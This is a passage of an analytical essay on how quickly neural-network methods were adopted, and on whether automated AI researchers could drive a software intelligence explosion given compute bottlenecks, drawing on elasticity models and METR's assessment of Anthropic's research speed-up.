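Most methods in the table since 2017 change one part of a Transformer or its training. Before 2012, refinements often went unused until the method they improved was adopted. LSTM's forget gate dates from 2000, and CTC, which removed the need to label every slice of sound, dates from 2006. Both reached Google's speech products in 2015, after 15 and 9 years. Companies already train Transformers, so they can adopt a refinement without that delay. Lags for refinements have almost certainly fallen, but this could have happened without anyone becoming better at recognising good ideas.

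The refinements are also mostly small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that better core learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

There are too few new architectures to show whether their lags have shortened. The Transformer took only a year, but it could draw on the data and tasks already used for LSTM networks. Adoption has been slower for a form of attention that updates a small memory by a correction rule instead of comparing every pair of words. Researchers proposed it for Transformers in 2021, and Alibaba's Qwen team adopted a later version in its main line of models in February 2026, Raschka reports. The team still kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the layers.

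Secrecy makes all these dates less reliable. DeepSeek first described multi-head latent attention, which saves memory, in the May 2024 report on a model that already used it. The recorded lag is zero, but the company must have invented and tested the method earlier. Kimi K2 used it 14 months after the report and GLM-5 after 21 months, and these lags are a better measure of how quickly an idea spreads. Secrecy can also make a lag look too long, if a company uses a published method for years without saying so. Barnett's catalogue covers only open models, so it misses both kinds of case at laboratories that publish little.

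## What the lags imply for automated AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that leads to their successors. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If such systems could do all of this work, better AI would find better algorithms, which would make better AI, and progress might keep speeding up without any new chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. People who expect one and people who doubt it can both find support in the history of neural networks.

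### Two arguments from the same history

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Neural network methods paid off only once researchers had enough compute to run them at scale.
2. Future methods will also need compute, because researchers have to try a method to find out whether it works, and some methods show their advantage only in large networks.
3. Automated researchers add labour but not chips.
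4. They will therefore speed up progress only a little.

AlexNet fits the first premise well. More interest in neural networks might have brought it forward by two to seven years out of 23, which would make progress only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. The third premise may even be too generous, because automated researchers also run on chips. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that runs more of these researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 a day of coding agents to over $7,000 a day during the summer of 2026.

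The refinements support the opposite argument, that more researchers would have sped up progress. Machines of about 1990 were fast enough to test dropout, shifted images, better starting weights and LSTM's forget gate, and a few gaming cards from 2015 could have trained the diffusion model of 2020. These changes came late because nobody had thought of them, and thousands of tireless researchers would probably have done so sooner. For diffusion models, more interest might have cut the five years to two or three, making progress 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast.

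None of these speed-ups was measured, and compute kept getting cheaper, so they do not show what extra researchers could have achieved with a fixed amount of compute. Thousands of copies of one AI model might also make the same errors in judgment. In the 1970s and 1980s, adding more researchers who distrusted gradient descent would not have helped much.

### How labour and compute combine

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

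Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, all as multiples of today's level. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits progress however much labour there is. Otherwise, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

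With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

Suppose compute stays at K = 1. Doubling labour then raises the pace of progress to 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33 times the old pace, and multiplying labour by ten raises it to 1.82 times. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and the pace approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so adding researchers can at most double the pace.

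With equal weights, the cap is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no cap |

With ten times the labour, the top and bottom rows differ by less than a factor of two, so the first years of automated research may reveal little about where the cap is. The cap also depends on the weights, and the twofold cap becomes fourfold if compute has a weight of 25% instead of 50%.

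### Davidson's case against a low cap

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI researchers who doubted an explosion cited an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a cap of 5 or 6 times today's pace.

Davidson thinks such figures are a poor guide to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues became as good as the best one instead of the median one.

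Davidson also replies that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these don't need less compute over time because the largest models grow as well. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world had enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured improvement to running a few scale-dependent methods with ever more compute. If they are right, the measured rate could have stayed steady even while researchers were making fewer discoveries.

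Davidson also finds a cap below ten implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failures early and make every part of the software more efficient. This judgement rests partly on talks with AI researchers, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low cap. Davidson's preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

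### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace staff with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. They fitted

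log(compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage/price of compute)

to 27 yearly observations and got σ = 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in the relative wage goes with 28% more research compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and fixed compute would not cap progress.

Their second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models. This gave σ = −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers would not help unless the company also ran more of these large experiments.

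Whether an explosion is plausible depends on the choice between these versions. When σ is above 1, an explosion can happen if better algorithms add researchers faster than new ideas get harder to find. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

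Their data cannot settle the matter. They had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same in every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The formula behind the first estimate treats increases in compute purchases as a response to prices, but companies bought more partly because they had learned that larger models work better.

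### Training compute as a second bottleneck

A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter raises another difficulty. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on r, the return to research. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2^r. If r is above 1 and AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and progress explodes. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

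The essay identifies two errors in these estimates, one that makes r too low and one that makes it too high. Many of the estimates assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The essay's best guess is about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50, which would make r several times larger. The estimates also attribute the whole improvement to research effort, when much of it may have come from training larger models with the same few scale-dependent methods, a gain that automated researchers with fixed hardware would not get.

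Better training data may be a way around the bottleneck. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and imitating a model does not directly show how to surpass the best existing one.

The essay argues that an explosion is less likely than not, but gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a year, which is within Davidson's range. Other forecasts differ more. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

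### The speed-up at Anthropic

Evidence from inside a leading AI company appeared in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

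The main public evidence is that an index combining many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other laboratories lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

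METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI. One employee said that people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company are compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models also improve because companies train them with more compute, which AI researchers do not directly speed up. Suppose that algorithms used to provide 60% of progress and training compute 40%. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve 2.67 times as fast, since 0.6 × 2.67 + 0.4 = 2. If labour and experiments have equal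 weights and σ is 1, labour must then rise by a factor of 2.67², or about sevenfold. Cotra's own range is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find.

The same numbers allow a rough test of the elasticity. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, no amount of labour could have made algorithms improve 2.67 times as fast. If labour rose twelvefold, AI caused the whole speed-up and research compute kept to its old trend, σ would be about 0.74, close to the manufacturing figure. The cap on the speed-up from extra labour would then be about sevenfold. But the twelvefold figure comes from a poll of staff, which is very loose evidence, and the other two assumptions are doubtful.

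### Did compute grow as well?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research compute is a different matter. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and a company has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

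software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs triple, labour contributes a factor of 1.8 and compute a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, so AI would directly account for less than half of the speed-up.

This is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, not a measurement of its chips. Credit is also hard to divide between inputs that depend on each other, since the extra experiments might not have been worth running without AI to program them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to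 see how laboratories allocate compute. Figures for 2025 and 2026 would show whether research compute rose with the use of AI.

The speed-up may also have had little to do with AI systems doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, so the company may have adopted the same kind of training on a large scale a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three of four measures and also links it to reasoning models. If so, Anthropic's jump would be a late payoff for reinforcement learning, but that would not by itself explain why METR's interviewees were trying so many more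 ideas.

### Mathematics as a preview

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress in mathematics. Models that could barely solve school competition problems in 2024 were settling famous open questions by late 2026, and one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They succeeded mainly by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and Patel thinks both are useful in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories as well as solutions, whereas a company is satisfied with any recipe that makes training more efficient.

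Mathematics is a better comparison for finding ideas in AI research than for testing them. A computer can check a finished proof without training anything, but a proposed training method may need a large run before anyone knows whether it works. Success in mathematics therefore shows what abundant labour can do where experiments don't limit progress.

Patel's example from AI research is the Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen that attention could carry information across long sequences and make training easier to parallelise. Douglas has not finished his essay making this case. Hardware would not have been much of an obstacle, since the Transformer translation model took about a third as long to train as each of Sutskever's 2014 LSTM translators, using the same number of GPUs,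 though newer ones. An inventor in mid-2015 would have had Highway Networks, but not yet the simpler residual connection.

### Where the analogy is weak

Six methods are a small sample, and they share more than backpropagation. Many of the same people worked on several of them, and each payoff made it easier to raise money for the next. The list also leaves out methods that had all the compute they needed and still failed. There was no period in this history when research labour grew a thousandfold while compute stayed constant. Cheaper computing attracted researchers, so the two grew together. MIT FutureTech's case for hardware as the binding constraint has the same limitation.

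The largest difference is how much compute laboratories have. A hundred NVIDIA H100 chips could train AlexNet more than 6,000 times in a day. An automated researcher with those chips could repeat almost any experiment from before 2012 in seconds or minutes, so the slow trial and error that gwern blames for much of the delay would disappear for networks of that size.

But the largest models have grown too. In 2012, two gaming cards were enough to train the best image network. The hundred H100s would need about three years to pretrain DeepSeek's 2024 base model. Compute is far less of a constraint than it was for LeCun or Hochreiter if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but it may be as much of a constraint as ever if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on whether experiments have to grow in this way.

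Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text shows that small test models can mislead even a well-equipped laboratory. OpenAI had far more compute in 2020 than any neural network researcher had before 2012. Finding a similar mistake that appears only at the scale of today's largest models would take a very large training run, however many automated researchers were looking for it.
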